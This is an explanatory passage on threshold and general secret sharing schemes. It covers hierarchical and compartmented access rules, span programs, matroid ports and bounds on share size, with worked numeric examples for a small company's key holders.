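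The test also settled a question that Tassa had left open. A conjunctive rule requires all the minimums and a disjunctive rule requires only one, and Tassa asked whether rules in between could have ideal schemes. Suppose a firm has directors, managers and clerks, and a team must meet any two of three minimums: one director, two people ranked manager or higher, and three people in total. One director with two clerks qualifies, as do two managers with one clerk. Neither team would still qualify if it lost a member or replaced one with someone of lower rank, and clerks are the lowest level in both, so no ideal scheme exists. Farràs and Padró found that this is true of all such in-between rules, as long as every holder belongs to some minimal authorized set.

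A hierarchical rule that fails the test is not ideal, and any perfect scheme for it must have at least one share that is at least 50% larger than the secret. But no share has to be larger than the secret multiplied by the number of descriptions. The rule for the directors, managers and clerks has three descriptions, so the largest share for a 256-bit key would be between 48 and 96 bytes. Shares of that size are hardly a reason for a small firm to choose a different rule.

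### Schemes that avoid the search for identities

Several researchers have looked for disjunctive schemes with a fixed procedure, so that the dealer never has to search for suitable identities or rely on chance. Some of these schemes turned out to be insecure.

*Asymptotically ideal Disjunctive Hierarchical Secret Sharing Scheme with an Explicit Construction* (Ding, Wang and colleagues, 2026) breaks a scheme from 1998. Its example has three senior and four junior holders, and any two seniors or any three people should be able to recover the secret. One choice of identities leaves three juniors unable to recover it, while another lets two juniors do so. The 1998 designers had counted as many equations as unknowns and concluded that there must be a unique solution, but Birkhoff interpolation shows why equal numbers do not guarantee one.

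Li, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Novel CRT-based Asymptotically Ideal Disjunctive Hierarchical Secret Sharing Scheme*, found a different flaw in a scheme from 2024. That scheme uses one polynomial for the seniors and another for everyone together. The dealer publishes a correction for each senior so that they can use the same share with either polynomial. But with three seniors, the corrections reveal the whole difference between the two polynomials. Any two juniors can then convert their shares into senior ones and recover the secret. The same attack breaks a scheme from 2021.

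Ding and colleagues' own scheme also publishes corrections, but they don't reveal how the levels are related. Each senior holder gets a random number as a share and puts it through a different one-way function, which is easy to calculate but hard to reverse, for each level's threshold. The corrections turn the results into the values that each threshold needs. The dealer would publish three numbers for the company's disjunctive rule, and 227 for levels of 10, 100 and 1,000 people with minimums of 2, 3 and 4.

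The dealer's work is quick and needs no search, but the scheme does not provide perfect secrecy. Two executives with unlimited computing power could test every possible secret against the published numbers and rule out almost all of them. The paper presents small shares as an advantage, since the prime only has to be larger than the number of holders. But with a prime that small, an ordinary computer could run the same test, so a secure version needs a large prime.

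That leaves little reason to prefer it to Tassa's scheme. Even with 1,000 holders and a highest minimum of 20, Tassa's formula guarantees that suitable identities exist once the prime has about 146 bits. With a 256-bit prime, the chance that random identities fail is negligible. Secrecy holds however much computing power an attacker has.

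## How can a rule demand people from different groups?

Officers and executives cannot replace each other under the board's original rule, so the dealer needs a scheme that counts each group separately instead of ranking them.

A compartmented rule can set lower or upper bounds on the groups. With *lower bounds*, a team needs a minimum number of people from each group and a minimum number in total. For example, the officer-and-executives rule requires at least one officer, at least two executives and at least three people in total. With *upper bounds*, a team needs a minimum number in total, but only a limited number of people from each group count toward it. Adding more people from a group never disqualifies a team, so the rule is still monotone.

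### Split the secret, then share the parts

The earlier scheme for one officer and ten executives also works for the officer-and-executives rule. To share a secret s, the dealer gives both officers the same random number r and splits s − r among the executives under a 2-of-3 threshold.

Let the secret be 42, the prime 101 and the dealer's random draw r = 60. The remainder is 42 − 60 = −18, which is 83 modulo 101. The dealer hides it in the random line 83 + 11x and gives C, D and E the line's values at x = 1, 2 and 3, which are 94, 4 and 15 modulo 101.

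- A, C and D can recover the secret. The two executives calculate 2 × 94 − 4 = 184, which is 83 modulo 101. Adding A's 60 gives 143, which is 42.
- A, B and C cannot. B's number is the same as A's, and C has only one point on an unknown line, so all 101 secrets are equally likely, as in Shamir's scheme.
- C, D and E cannot either. They know that the remainder is 83, but r could be any number from 0 to 100.

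Every unauthorized set fits inside either a team of two officers and one executive or the team of three executives, so these two cases are enough to prove that the scheme is perfect. It is ideal because each person holds a single number. One drawback is that the officers' shares are identical, so nobody can tell from them which officer took part.

Simmons compared two geometric schemes for his treaty example, in which two Russians and two Americans must agree. In one, the two teams' points together determine a three-dimensional space that crosses a public line at the secret point. In the other, each team finds its own point on the public line, and the secret is the sum of the two points. The second scheme is the geometric form of split-then-share. Simmons preferred it because each share has two coordinates instead of four, although only one coordinate of a share has to stay secret in either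 scheme.

A rule can also set a threshold for how many groups must agree. If any two of three departments must agree, the dealer splits the key 2-of-3 and then splits each department's share among its staff. *Crucial and Redundant Shares and Compartments in Secret Sharing* (Schillinger and Schindelhauer, 2019) describes a vault that needs a majority of the staff in two departments, plus a manager or deputy from each of two departments. The paper's scheme still gives each person only one share.

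### When the total is larger than the minimums

Suppose the board also wants four people in all. With the company's five holders, the new rule is a 4-of-5 threshold, because any four of them include at least one officer and two executives. The groups matter again if the company appoints a third officer, F, and a fourth executive, G. The rule then authorizes 30 of the 35 possible teams of four. It excludes the team of four executives and the four teams of three officers and one executive.

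Split-then-share no longer works, because one officer and two executives can recover both parts without a fourth person. A simple fix is to split the secret into three parts. Each officer receives the first part, the executives share the second under a 2-of-4 threshold, and all seven people share the third under a 4-of-7 threshold. This scheme is perfect. It requires each person to store two numbers, which few companies would mind.

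Brickell proved that one number per person is enough to enforce such a rule. In his method, the dealer computes each share by multiplying random numbers by public multipliers and adding the results. A team can recover the secret when some weighted sum of its shares equals the secret, so the dealer has to choose multipliers that make this possible only for the teams the rule allows.

Farràs, Martí-Farré and Padró (2012), in *Ideal Multipartite Secret Sharing Schemes*, show how to arrange the random numbers. Each group has as many of its own as its minimum, and all groups have some in common, as many as the total exceeds the sum of the minimums. Here the officers have one number, u, the executives have two, v and w, and everyone has m in common. The dealer can make the secret u + v and hand out these shares:

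- An officer with identity i receives u + im.
- An executive with identity j receives v + jw + j²m.

Two officers can work out u and m. If two executives join them, the team can remove m from the executives' shares and find v. Alternatively, three executives can work out v, w and m, and one officer's share then gives u. A third officer or a fourth executive adds no information.

One officer and two executives have three shares but four unknowns. If the officer's identity is i and the executives' are j and k, the team can eliminate w, which leaves the secret plus (i − jk)m. The random number m hides the secret unless i = jk. An officer with identity 6 could recover the key with executives 2 and 3, without a fourth person. Giving the officers identities 1 to 3 and the executives 4 to 7 prevents this, because the products jk then range from 20 to 42, above every officer's identity and below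 the prime 101.

The number of combinations to check can grow exponentially with the number of holders. Farràs and colleagues prove that suitable multipliers exist once the field (here, the numbers modulo the prime) has at least C(n+1, k) elements, where n is the number of holders and k the size of the smallest teams. This minimum is 70 for the seven-person company and about 2 × 10²⁹ for 100 holders and teams of 50, which is still less than a 128-bit prime. Finding the multipliers is harder. Brickell's method avoids the checks but needs an extremely large field.

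### One line for each group

*Multipartite Secret Sharing by Bivariate Interpolation* lets the dealer choose at random instead. Tassa and Dyn give each holder a public position in a plane, with each group on its own parallel line. The shares are values of a polynomial in x and y.

With two groups, every rule with lower bounds can also be written with upper bounds. "Four people, with at least one officer and two executives" means the same as "four people, counting at most two officers and three executives". The officers' polynomial therefore has two coefficients and the executives' has three:

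p(y) = 5 + 9y (mod 101)

q(y) = 11 + 13y + 4y² (mod 101)

The dealer combines them into P(x, y) = (1 − x)p(y) + xq(y), which equals p on the line x = 0 and q on the line x = 1. The secret is 42, the sum of all five coefficients of p and q, which equals p(1) + q(1). No holder may have y = 1.

| Holders | Positions (x, y) | Shares |
|---|---|---|
| Officers A, B, F | (0,2), (0,3), (0,4) | 23, 32, 41 |
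| Executives C, D, E, G | (1,2), (1,3), (1,4), (1,5) | 53, 86, 26, 75 |

Finding five unknown coefficients normally takes five shares. Since four people should be enough, the dealer publishes one value of P at a point on neither line, P(2, 6) = 2q(6) − p(6) = 3.

When A, C, D and E meet, the executives' three points determine q, which gives q(1) = 28 and q(6) = 31. The published value then gives p(6) = 62 − 3 = 59. A's share is p(2) = 23, so p rises by 36 over four steps, or 9 per step, and p(1) = 14. The secret is 14 + 28 = 42.

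The four executives together know q and p(6), but one point does not determine p. Three officers and one executive know p but only two points on q, including the one they get from the published value. Neither team learns anything about the secret.

As with Brickell's multipliers, some choices fail. If the dealer had published P(2, 7), which is 23, then A, C and G could have recovered the secret on their own:

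(23 + 6 × 23 + 8 × 53 − 5 × 75) / 5 = 42

The first 23 is the published value, and the second is A's share. With the value at (2, 6), no team of three can do this.

In general, the dealer picks the positions at random. The probability that any authorized team fails, or that any unauthorized set learns something, is at most

C(n+1, s) · c / q

Here s is the required total, q is now the size of the field, and c is a constant that depends only on the number of groups and their limits. For the seven-person company, C(n+1, s) is again 70. Tassa and Dyn conclude that the dealer can skip the checks with fields of the size used in cryptography, unless the organization or its thresholds are exceptionally large.

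With three or more groups, lower and upper bounds are no longer interchangeable. For lower bounds, Tassa and Dyn first build a scheme for the dual rule, which authorizes exactly the sets of people that could block the original one. A set can block if it has enough people overall or enough from any single group. Each group's polynomial equals the secret at y = 0, so enough members of one group can find the secret without the other groups. A standard conversion then turns this into a scheme for the original rule, with shares of the same size.

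### Keeping one department from dominating

Suppose a company has three key holders in each of its engineering, legal and finance departments. Its rule requires four people but counts no more than two from any department. An intruder who controls all three engineers still needs two people from other departments, but would need only one under a plain 4-of-9 threshold.

In Tassa and Dyn's scheme, each department has its own line in the plane and a polynomial with two coefficients. Two members' shares determine their department's polynomial, so a third adds nothing. The three departments' polynomials have six coefficients in all. The dealer publishes two values, so the team must supply four more.

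Lower bounds could also limit the engineers. If the rule requires four people with at least one from each department, no department can supply more than two members of a four-person team. But this rule gives every department a veto, since nobody can use the key if all the lawyers refuse. With the upper bounds, two engineers and two people from finance can act without the lawyers. A company should use lower bounds if it needs every department's consent, and upper bounds if it only wants to keep any one department from dominating.

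A rule that counts at most one person from a group is especially simple to enforce, because the dealer can give everyone in the group the same share. Schillinger and Schindelhauer use this for a vault that needs the owner, the head of security and two other people, who may not both be shift leaders. The dealer masks the vault's secret with two random numbers, gives one to the owner and the other to the head of security, and then splits the masked secret under a 2-of-4 threshold. Three managers get one share each, and all three shift leaders get copies of the fourth. The eight people hold eight numbers in total, whereas a separate scheme for each permitted pair drawn from the managers and shift leaders would require 26.

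### Which rules for several groups have ideal schemes?

Every rule with lower or upper bounds has an ideal scheme, however many groups there are. Organizations can also write rules that fit neither pattern, and Farràs and colleagues studied which of these have ideal schemes. They found three conditions that every ideal rule must meet, provided that each holder belongs to some minimal authorized team:

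- Minimal teams drawn from exactly the same groups all have the same size.
- If all the groups in one minimal team also appear in another, the first team is no larger than the second.
- If a minimal team draws on exactly the groups that appear in two others, it is no larger than those two teams combined.

Suppose a rule lets two engineers and two lawyers use a key, or one engineer, one lawyer and one auditor. The first team draws on fewer groups than the second but has more people, which breaks the second condition. No ideal scheme therefore exists for this rule, and the largest share must grow by at least 50%, as with hierarchical rules.

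A rule can pass these three tests and still have no ideal scheme. For two or three groups, the researchers give a complete test, based on how many independent numbers the shares of each combination of groups contain. For four or more groups, their test can rule out an ideal scheme but cannot always confirm one. Two of their four-group examples differ only in whether one person from the first group and two from the third can act without anyone else. The rule that allows this has no ideal scheme, while the rule that requires another person has one. No known method efficiently constructs an ideal scheme for every rule that has one.

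### The groups must be independent

All these schemes assume that shares in different groups are controlled independently. The mathematics guarantees that two officers' shares and one executive's share reveal nothing, but it doesn't protect against an administrator who can read everyone's device. Some organizations have failed to keep their groups separate.

As a rough calculation, suppose each of the company's original five holders has an independent 5% chance of losing a share to an intruder. The intruder then has about a 1 in 1,400 chance of getting at least one officer's share and at least two executives' shares. If one administrator account can read all three executives' shares, and the intruder also has a 5% chance of taking over that account, the risk rises to about 1 in 180. If the account can read the officers' shares too, the risk is about 1 in 20, roughly the same as if the administrator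 held the whole key.

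## Can any approval rule be turned into shares?

Each scheme described so far suits one family of rules, such as weights, ranks or groups. A dealer can also turn any other monotone rule into shares, using one of three general methods that differ mainly in how many numbers the holders have to keep.

### One part for every group that can block the key

The most obvious method is to split the key separately for each minimal authorized set. The officer-and-executives rule has six of these sets, each with three members, so the five holders would keep 18 numbers in all.

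Benaloh and Leichter describe Ito, Saito and Nishizeki's 1987 method roughly as splitting the key once for each authorized set, but explain that the exact method is more efficient. It starts from the smallest groups that can block use of the key by refusing to participate, which in the example are {A,B}, {C,D}, {C,E} and {D,E}. The dealer splits the key only once, into one part per blocking group, and gives every member of a group a copy of that group's part.

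Let the secret again be 42 and the prime 101. The parts could be 60, 20, 30 and 33, which add up to 143, or 42 modulo 101. A and B both get 60. C gets 20 and 30, D gets 20 and 33, and E gets 30 and 33. A, C and D together have all four parts. A, B and C lack 33, while C, D and E lack 60. Since the missing part could be any number from 0 to 100, neither team learns anything about the secret.

The holders now keep eight numbers instead of 18. For thresholds, however, the method is as cumbersome as the padlocks in Shamir's puzzle. Each part corresponds to a lock, and each copy of a part to a key. Ogawa (2007), in *Optimal Multiple Assignments Based on Integer Programming in Secret Sharing Schemes*, looked for better ways to assign the parts.

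### Following the formula

Benaloh and Leichter's own method follows the wording of the rule. The officer-and-executives rule can be written as "(A or B) and (any two of C, D and E)". The dealer starts with the secret and works inward through the formula:

- At an "or", every branch gets the same value.
- At an "and", the dealer splits the value into random numbers that add up to it, one for each branch.
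- At a threshold, the dealer uses Shamir's scheme to give each branch a share of the value.

Each holder keeps the value that reaches their name. For the officer-and-executives rule, this produces the earlier split-then-share scheme, with five numbers in all.

The number of shares equals the number of times the formula names a holder, so it depends on how the rule is written. Without thresholds, the shortest way to write "any two of C, D and E" is "(C and D) or (E and (C or D))", which names holders five times and brings the total to seven shares.

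| Method | A | B | C | D | E | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One split per minimal authorized set | 3 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 18 |
| One part per blocking group | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 8 |
| Formula with only "and" and "or" | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 7 |
| Formula with a threshold | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 5 |

Benaloh and Leichter prove that the method is secure by working through the formula one step at a time. A team that fails an "and" lacks the value of at least one branch, a team that fails an "or" lacks the value of every branch, and a team that fails a threshold has too few shares to learn anything.

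The proof requires the dealer to draw new random numbers at every step. For example, the four trustees form two fixed pairs, A with B and C with D. If the dealer splits 42 into 60 and 83 for both pairs, A holds 60 and D holds 83, so A and D can recover the secret even though they are not a pair.

### Monotone span programs

Karchmer and Wigderson, in *On Span Programs*, replaced the formula with a matrix. In a *monotone span program*, each row belongs to a holder, and a holder may have several. The program also has a fixed target vector, usually (1, 0, 0, …). It accepts a set of holders if their rows *span* the target, meaning the holders can multiply their rows by suitable numbers and add the results to get the target.

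The matrix for the officer-and-executives rule needs three columns, one each for the secret s, the random number r that the officers receive, and the slope a of the line that the dealer draws for the executives. Setting s = 42, r = 60 and a = 11 gives the same shares as in the earlier split-then-share example.

| Holder | s | r | a | Share (mod 101) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, officer | 0 | 1 | 0 | 60 |
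| B, officer | 0 | 1 | 0 | 60 |
| C, executive | 1 | −1 | 1 | 94 |
| D, executive | 1 | −1 | 2 | 4 |
| E, executive | 1 | −1 | 3 | 15 |

The dealer calculates each share from its row. For example, D's share is 42 − 60 + 2 × 11 = 4.

When A, D and E meet, they look for multipliers that turn their rows into the target:

1 × (0, 1, 0) + 3 × (1, −1, 2) − 2 × (1, −1, 3) = (1, 0, 0)

The same multipliers recover the secret from their shares:

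1 × 60 + 3 × 4 − 2 × 15 = 42

The three executives cannot combine their rows to get the target, (1, 0, 0). In each of their rows, the second number is the negative of the first. The same is true of any combination of these rows, so a combination that starts with 1 must have −1 as its second number.

They also learn nothing about the secret. Suppose the dealer had added 8 to both s and r, making the secret 50 and the officers' number 68. The executives' rows subtract r from s, so their shares would still be 94, 4 and 15. The same is true for any other number, so every possible secret fits their shares equally well. For A, B and C, the dealer could add 8 to s and subtract 8 from a, which leaves their shares unchanged.

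Kim, Kwon and Lee (2021), in *Linear Secret-Sharing Schemes for k-uniform access structures*, give a short proof that in a linear scheme, every set of holders can either recover the whole secret or learn nothing about it. If a set's rows do not span the target, one can change the secret and the random numbers together without changing any of that set's shares.

### Why span programs and linear schemes are the same thing

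A secret sharing scheme is *linear* if every number in a share is a fixed weighted sum of the secret and the dealer's random numbers. The weights for each number form one row of a matrix. If a team can recover the secret by multiplying its numbers by certain multipliers and adding the results, whatever random numbers the dealer drew, then the same multipliers must combine the team's rows into the target. Every linear scheme is therefore a span program. Conversely, a dealer can use any monotone span program to calculate shares, as in the example.

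Together, the holders keep one value for each row. Shamir's scheme for three people has rows of the form (1, x, x²). Tassa's scheme for "three people, at least one an officer" uses the same rows for officers but gives executives the derivative, (0, 1, 2x). Beimel, Gál and Paterson noted in *Lower Bounds for Monotone Span Programs* (1994) that most schemes known at the time were linear. Garg and colleagues' weighted scheme, which uses remainders, is not linear.

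The formula method also produces linear schemes, so every monotone rule has a span program. Some rules have a span program much smaller than any formula for them, because numbers in a matrix can cancel out.

Suppose a company has one key holder for each pair of its offices. A team may use the key if its pairs include a round trip with an odd number of legs, such as London–Paris, Paris–Rome and Rome–London. To share a secret bit, the dealer draws a random bit for each office and gives each holder the sum, modulo 2, of the secret and the bits for that holder's two offices. When the holders on a round trip add their shares, each office's bit appears twice and cancels, leaving the secret, which appears an odd number of times.

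Beimel and colleagues found a rule whose span program has only one row per holder, while any circuit of "and" and "or" gates for that rule must grow faster than the number of holders. In *Superpolynomial Lower Bounds for Monotone Span Programs*, Babai, Gál and Wigderson (1999) found a more extreme case, in which the span program grows in proportion to the number of holders but the formula grows exponentially. Companies rarely write rules like these, so a formula is usually enough. For some other rules, every known method needs enormous shares.

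### From a written policy to a matrix

Before software can produce a matrix, someone has to rewrite the policy as nested thresholds. An "and" is a threshold that needs all its branches, and an "or" needs only one. *Monotone Span Programs* (plus/minus epsilon, 2019) gives the example "user1 && user2 || admin", where "&&" means "and" and "||" means "or". Programming languages usually apply "and" first, so the administrator can act alone. A manager might think the line requires user1 and either user2 or the administrator, so a written policy should have brackets.

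Fehr (2025), in *Linear Codes for Secret Sharing*, programmed a method by Liu, Cao and Wong that turns nested thresholds into a matrix:

1. The outermost threshold starts with the vector (1).
2. A threshold that needs k of its branches adds k − 1 columns. It gives branch number i its own vector, followed by i, i² and so on up to the power k − 1.
3. When a branch reaches a holder's name, its vector becomes one of that holder's rows, with zeros in any remaining columns.

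In the officer-and-executives rule, the outermost threshold needs both branches and gives (1, 1) to the officers' branch and (1, 2) to the executives'. The 2-of-3 threshold adds a third column, so C, D and E get the rows (1, 2, 1), (1, 2, 2) and (1, 2, 3). The "or" between A and B adds no columns, so both officers get (1, 1, 0). This matrix differs from the earlier one but accepts the same 12 sets.

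The method adds a row each time the policy names someone, so repeating names unnecessarily makes the matrix larger. Suppose C becomes an officer as well as an executive but may fill only one role at a time. The obvious change is to add "or (C and D and E)" to the old rule, which gives eight rows, but the equivalent rule "any three of these four: C, D, E, and (A or B)" gives only five. The software does not simplify the policy, so the person who writes it must do so.

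Fehr tested the method on a rule from the Stellar blockchain, a payment network in which each computer chooses which others to trust. The rule covers seven organizations with three computers each. It requires five organizations to agree, and an organization agrees when two of its three computers do. The program produced a matrix of 21 rows and 12 columns in less than a tenth of a second.

### Searching for the smallest matrix

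Fehr also tried a slower method by Tang, Gao and Zhang, which searches for the smallest possible matrix. It relies on a link between secret sharing and error-correcting codes.

In the example, the secret and the five shares form the list (42, 60, 60, 94, 4, 15), and the calculation that A, D and E used can be written as a recovery list, (1, −1, 0, 0, −3, 2). Multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding the results gives 0 modulo 101, and this holds for any secret and random numbers the dealer uses. The lists that the dealer can produce form a *linear code*, and the recovery lists belong to its *dual code*. *A short introduction to secret sharing from linear codes* (Karpman, 2023) explains Massey's result that minimal authorized sets correspond exactly to minimal recovery lists. A minimal recovery list uses the secret's entry and needs every holder it includes.

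Starting from the rule, the program writes a recovery list for each minimal authorized set, with unknown, nonzero numbers for the members and zeros for everyone else. For each maximal unauthorized set, meaning one that would become authorized if anyone else joined, it writes a list with 1 for the secret and zeros for the members, which describes a change to the secret that leaves the members' shares unchanged. The program then looks for numbers such that multiplying the matching entries of any recovery list and any list of the second kind, then adding the products, gives zero. If it finds them, the rule has an ideal scheme. Otherwise, it gives one holder an extra number and tries again.

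The search did not reduce how many numbers the holders needed in any of Fehr's three tests. For "one of A, B and C, and one of D and E", both methods gave each holder one number. For "A and B, or C with one of A, E and F", both methods needed six numbers for five holders. On the Stellar rule, the search was still listing unauthorized sets after several hours.

That failure was partly due to the program. Fehr estimated that there were at least 2,835 maximal unauthorized sets, but there are only 945. Each contains all three computers from four organizations and one computer from each of the other three, so a better program could list them almost instantly. It would still have to deal with 5,103 minimal authorized sets. Even a successful search would not have improved on the faster method, which had already given each computer a single number.

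A search is more promising when a rule's conditions overlap. For the company with three officers and four executives, everyone counts toward two conditions of the rule "at least one officer, at least two executives and at least four people", so the faster method gives 14 rows. Brickell showed that an ideal scheme with seven rows exists. Fehr recommends the search when small shares are essential and there are fewer than ten holders. The search is hardly worth the trouble for a company that can easily store a few extra numbers.

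### What shares cannot express

An access structure lists sets of people. It cannot include a date, a reason or a sequence of events, so some common conditions cannot be built into shares.

Suppose the board wants to let one officer and two executives use the key only until the end of December. Their shares are numbers that will still recover the key in January. The company can ask everyone to delete their shares, but it cannot be sure that nobody kept a copy.

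Shares cannot limit what a key is used for either. If the board allows the key to be used only for restoring backups, the team's shares produce the same key whatever the team plans to do with it. The company can have separate keys for backups and payments, each with its own rule, but shares cannot control what people do with a key once they have recovered it.

Shares also cannot enforce an order, such as "the executives must approve before the officer does". Recovery adds up numbers, and the sum is the same in any order. An officer can refuse to hand over a share until both executives have agreed, but then the order depends on the officer, not on the mathematics.

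### An objection is different from a veto

Another rule that can't be turned into shares is "one officer and two executives, unless the legal department objects". If L is a lawyer who objects, this rule authorizes {A,C,D} but not {A,C,D,L}, so it is not monotone. Giving L a share doesn't help, because A, C and D can combine their shares without it.

Karchmer and Wigderson also defined a general kind of span program that can express such rules, using rows that count only when a particular person is absent. A computer that knows who is present can evaluate these programs, but they can't be turned into shares, because someone would have to hold a number that stopped being usable as soon as L objected.

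The company can instead require the lawyer's consent. The rule becomes "one officer, two executives and L", which is monotone. The dealer adds a column to the matrix for a new random number, gives that number to L and subtracts it from each executive's share, so no team can recover the key without L. L's row is (0, 0, 0, 1), the officers' rows become (0, 1, 0, 0), and the executives' become (1, −1, x, −1).

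Requiring L's share gives L a veto, but it also stops the others when L says nothing, even if L is only on vacation. The board's original wording lets them go ahead in that case. Giving copies of L's share to three lawyers makes the key easier to recover, but then one lawyer's consent is enough even if the other two object. If the dealer instead splits L's share so that all three lawyers must take part, each has a veto.

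To let silence count as consent, the company can give the extra share to a server instead of a lawyer. The server could wait 24 hours after each request and release its share unless the legal department has objected. It could also check the date, the stated purpose or the order of approvals. The shares guarantee only that the server must take part, so the company has to trust it to apply the condition, as it would a hardware device that held the whole key. However, an attacker who takes over the server still needs an officer and two executives to use the key. If the server breaks down and nobody has a copy of its share, the company loses the key.

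## How large do the shares have to be?

The officer-and-executives rule needs only one number per holder, and no perfect scheme can use less. Other rules need larger shares. For the worst of them, the shares in the best known schemes grow exponentially with the number of holders, but nobody has proved that such large shares are necessary.

### Why a share is at least as large as the secret

Entropy gives an exact proof that D's share must be at least as large as the secret. Let H(D | A, C) be the uncertainty about D's share for someone who already has A's and C's. Those two shares reveal nothing about the secret S, and adding D's share determines it completely. A share cannot remove more uncertainty than it contains, so

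H(D | A, C) ≥ H(S | A, C) − H(S | A, C, D) = H(S) − 0 = H(S)

Williamson (2026) proves this in *Secret Sharing at the Shannon Ceiling*, and also proves that if either of two people could complete the same team, their shares must have at least as much information in common as the secret contains, even after discounting what the rest of the team knows. For example, A and B can each complete the team of C and D, and in the company's one-number scheme A and B hold the same number.

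Together, these facts show why some rules need larger shares. Suppose four holders, P, Q, R and T, sit in a row in that order, and any two neighbors may use the key. Let one unit be the amount of information in the secret.

- P and T know nothing about the secret, but adding R would authorize them. R's share therefore contains at least one unit that P and T lack, so P alone lacks it too.
- P and R know nothing either, but adding Q would authorize them. Q's share therefore contains at least one more unit that P and R lack.
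- P and R could each complete a pair with Q, so their shares have at least one unit in common that Q lacks.

Q's and R's shares together thus contain at least two units that P lacks and one that P has. These add up to at least three units, so Q or R must store at least 1.5 times as much as the secret.

The dealer can reach this limit by cutting a 256-bit key into two halves. The dealer splits the first half once between Q and Q's two neighbors, who both get the same part, and again, separately, between R and T. R then has two parts and everyone else has one. The dealer does the same for the second half with the row reversed, so Q has two parts. In total, Q and R store 48 bytes each, and P and T store 32 each.

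*Secret Sharing Schemes: Solved & Unsolved Problems* (Csirmaz, 2008) lists similar results for other rules based on pairs. When the pairs link all the holders together, the rule is ideal if the holders can be divided into groups so that two people can use the key exactly when they are in different groups. Otherwise, some share must be at least 1.5 times the size of the secret.

### Ideal rules come from matroids

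The rules that allow an ideal scheme have a structure that mathematicians had studied long before secret sharing. A *matroid* gives every set of objects a whole number called its rank, which behaves like the number of independent vectors in the set. Kühne and Yashfe (2022), in *On entropic and almost multilinear representability of matroids*, list three requirements. A set's rank is never more than its number of objects, it never falls when objects are added, and for any two sets X and Y,

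r(X ∪ Y) + r(X ∩ Y) ≤ r(X) + r(Y)

In the company's scheme, the objects are the secret and the five shares. The two officers' shares have rank 1, because they are the same number. The three executives' shares have rank 2, because any two of them determine the third. The shares of A, C and D have rank 3, and so do all six objects together.

A team is authorized exactly when adding the secret leaves its rank unchanged. For A, C and D, the rank stays at 3, so they are authorized. For C, D and E, it rises from 2 to 3, so they are not authorized.

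Brickell and Davenport showed in 1991 that every ideal scheme produces a matroid in this way. A rule obtained from a matroid by choosing one object as the secret is called a *matroid port*. Lehman introduced ports in 1964, fifteen years before Shamir's scheme.

Only some matroids come from ideal schemes. If vectors over a finite field can represent the matroid, the dealer can use them as the rows of a span program with one row per holder, which gives an ideal scheme. But Seymour proved in 1992 that no ideal scheme produces the Vámos matroid, which has eight objects. Other matroids have ideal schemes even though they can't be represented with one vector per object. *Five-Entropic Matroids Are Quinary* (Kalantari and Khazaei, 2026) gives the non-Pappus matroid as an example. Simonis and Ashikhmin represented each of its objects by a two-dimensional space instead of a vector, so the secret and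 every share are pairs of numbers modulo 3.

Marti-Farre and Padro proved in *On Secret Sharing Schemes, Matroids and Polymatroids* (2006) that any rule that is not a matroid port needs at least one share 1.5 times the size of the secret. This result is the source of the 50% increase for some hierarchical and compartmented rules.

Only ports without an ideal scheme can have a best possible ratio between 1 and 1.5. Csirmaz's example is a rule based on the Vámos matroid, for which that ratio is more than 1.11 and at most 1.33. *Symmetries in Linear Programming for Information Inequalities* (2022) notes that every matroid with seven or fewer objects, including the secret, can be represented by vectors, so such rules need at least seven holders. In a company with five holders and a 256-bit key, therefore, either everyone can store 32 bytes or someone must store at least 48.

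### No program can recognize every ideal rule

Martin asked in 1991 which rules have ideal schemes. Researchers have since found tests for particular families, such as weighted and hierarchical rules, but Kühne and Yashfe proved that no algorithm can determine for every rule whether it has an ideal scheme.

Their proof builds on a result about groups, the algebraic structures that describe symmetries. Slobodskoi proved in 1981 that no algorithm can always decide whether some finite group satisfies a given set of equations without making a particular element trivial. Kühne and Yashfe encode these equations in matroids so that a test for ideal schemes would also answer the question about groups.

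A more limited test does exist. An algorithm can determine whether vectors over some field represent a given matroid, and therefore whether a linear scheme with one number per holder is possible.

Other results fix the number of possible secrets. Kalantari and Khazaei proved that if the secret has five possible values, the rules with ideal schemes are exactly those whose matroids can be represented by vectors modulo 5. Earlier work had proved the same for two, three and four values, using the field of that size. For six values, a rule has an ideal scheme only if its matroid has a representation over every field. A 2-of-3 threshold therefore has an ideal scheme for secrets with three, four or five possible values, but not for two or six. The pattern fails for nine values because the non-Pappus matroid has an ideal scheme but no representation over the field with nine elements.

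These exceptions don't affect real keys, because a dealer can choose a large prime.

### From 2^n to 2^(n/2)

The general methods can require extremely large shares for an arbitrary rule. Researchers describe the worst case by an exponent c, where the shares for n holders are about 2^(cn) bits for a one-bit secret, ignoring slower-growing factors.

Ito, Saito and Nishizeki's 1987 method has an exponent of 1. Applebaum, Beimel and colleagues note in *Secret-Sharing Schemes for General and Uniform Access Structures* (2019) that nobody improved on this for over 30 years. Liu and Vaikuntanathan reduced the exponent to 0.994 in 2018. For 100 holders, this makes shares only about a third smaller, but it showed that an exponent below 1 is possible.

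Their approach uses the fact that most sets of holders contain about half of all the holders. It divides the rule into three parts, so that the dealer can use a different method for each: one for unusually small authorized sets, one for unusually large unauthorized sets, and one for sets near the middle. Later researchers improved these methods and lowered the exponent to 0.585 in 2021.

| Year | Researchers | Exponent for any scheme | Exponent for linear schemes |
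|---|---|---|---|
| 1987 | Ito, Saito and Nishizeki | 1 | 1 |
| 2018 | Liu and Vaikuntanathan | 0.994 | 0.999 |
| 2019 | Applebaum and colleagues | 0.892 | 0.942 |
| 2021 | Applebaum and Nir | 0.585 | 0.758 |
| 2026 | Nir | 0.494 | 0.5 |

Nir (2026), in *Resolving the Worst-Case Complexity of Linear Secret Sharing*, settled the question for linear schemes. Every rule for n holders has a linear scheme in which no share contains more than

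2^(⌈n/2⌉ − 1) + 1

field elements, where ⌈n/2⌉ is half of n, rounded up. The secret itself is one field element. The method works over every finite field, including the field with just the two elements 0 and 1.

### Nir's scheme for the officers and executives

Nir's scheme divides the holders into a left side, here the officers, and a right side, here the executives. Let the secret again be 42 and the prime 101.

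The dealer first draws a random number, called a *pad*, for each of the eight possible sets of executives, and gives it to every executive who is *not* in that set.

| Set of executives | Pad | Who receives it |
|---|---|---|
| nobody | 17 | C, D, E |
| C | 58 | D, E |
| D | 83 | C, E |
| E | 9 | C, D |
| C, D | 64 | E |
| C, E | 31 | D |
| D, E | 90 | C |
| C, D, E | 22 | nobody |

Next, the dealer masks the secret once for every set of officers. The mask is the sum of the pads for all the sets of executives that would be unauthorized together with those officers. A, B, or both of them still need two executives, so in each case the mask is the sum of the first four pads:

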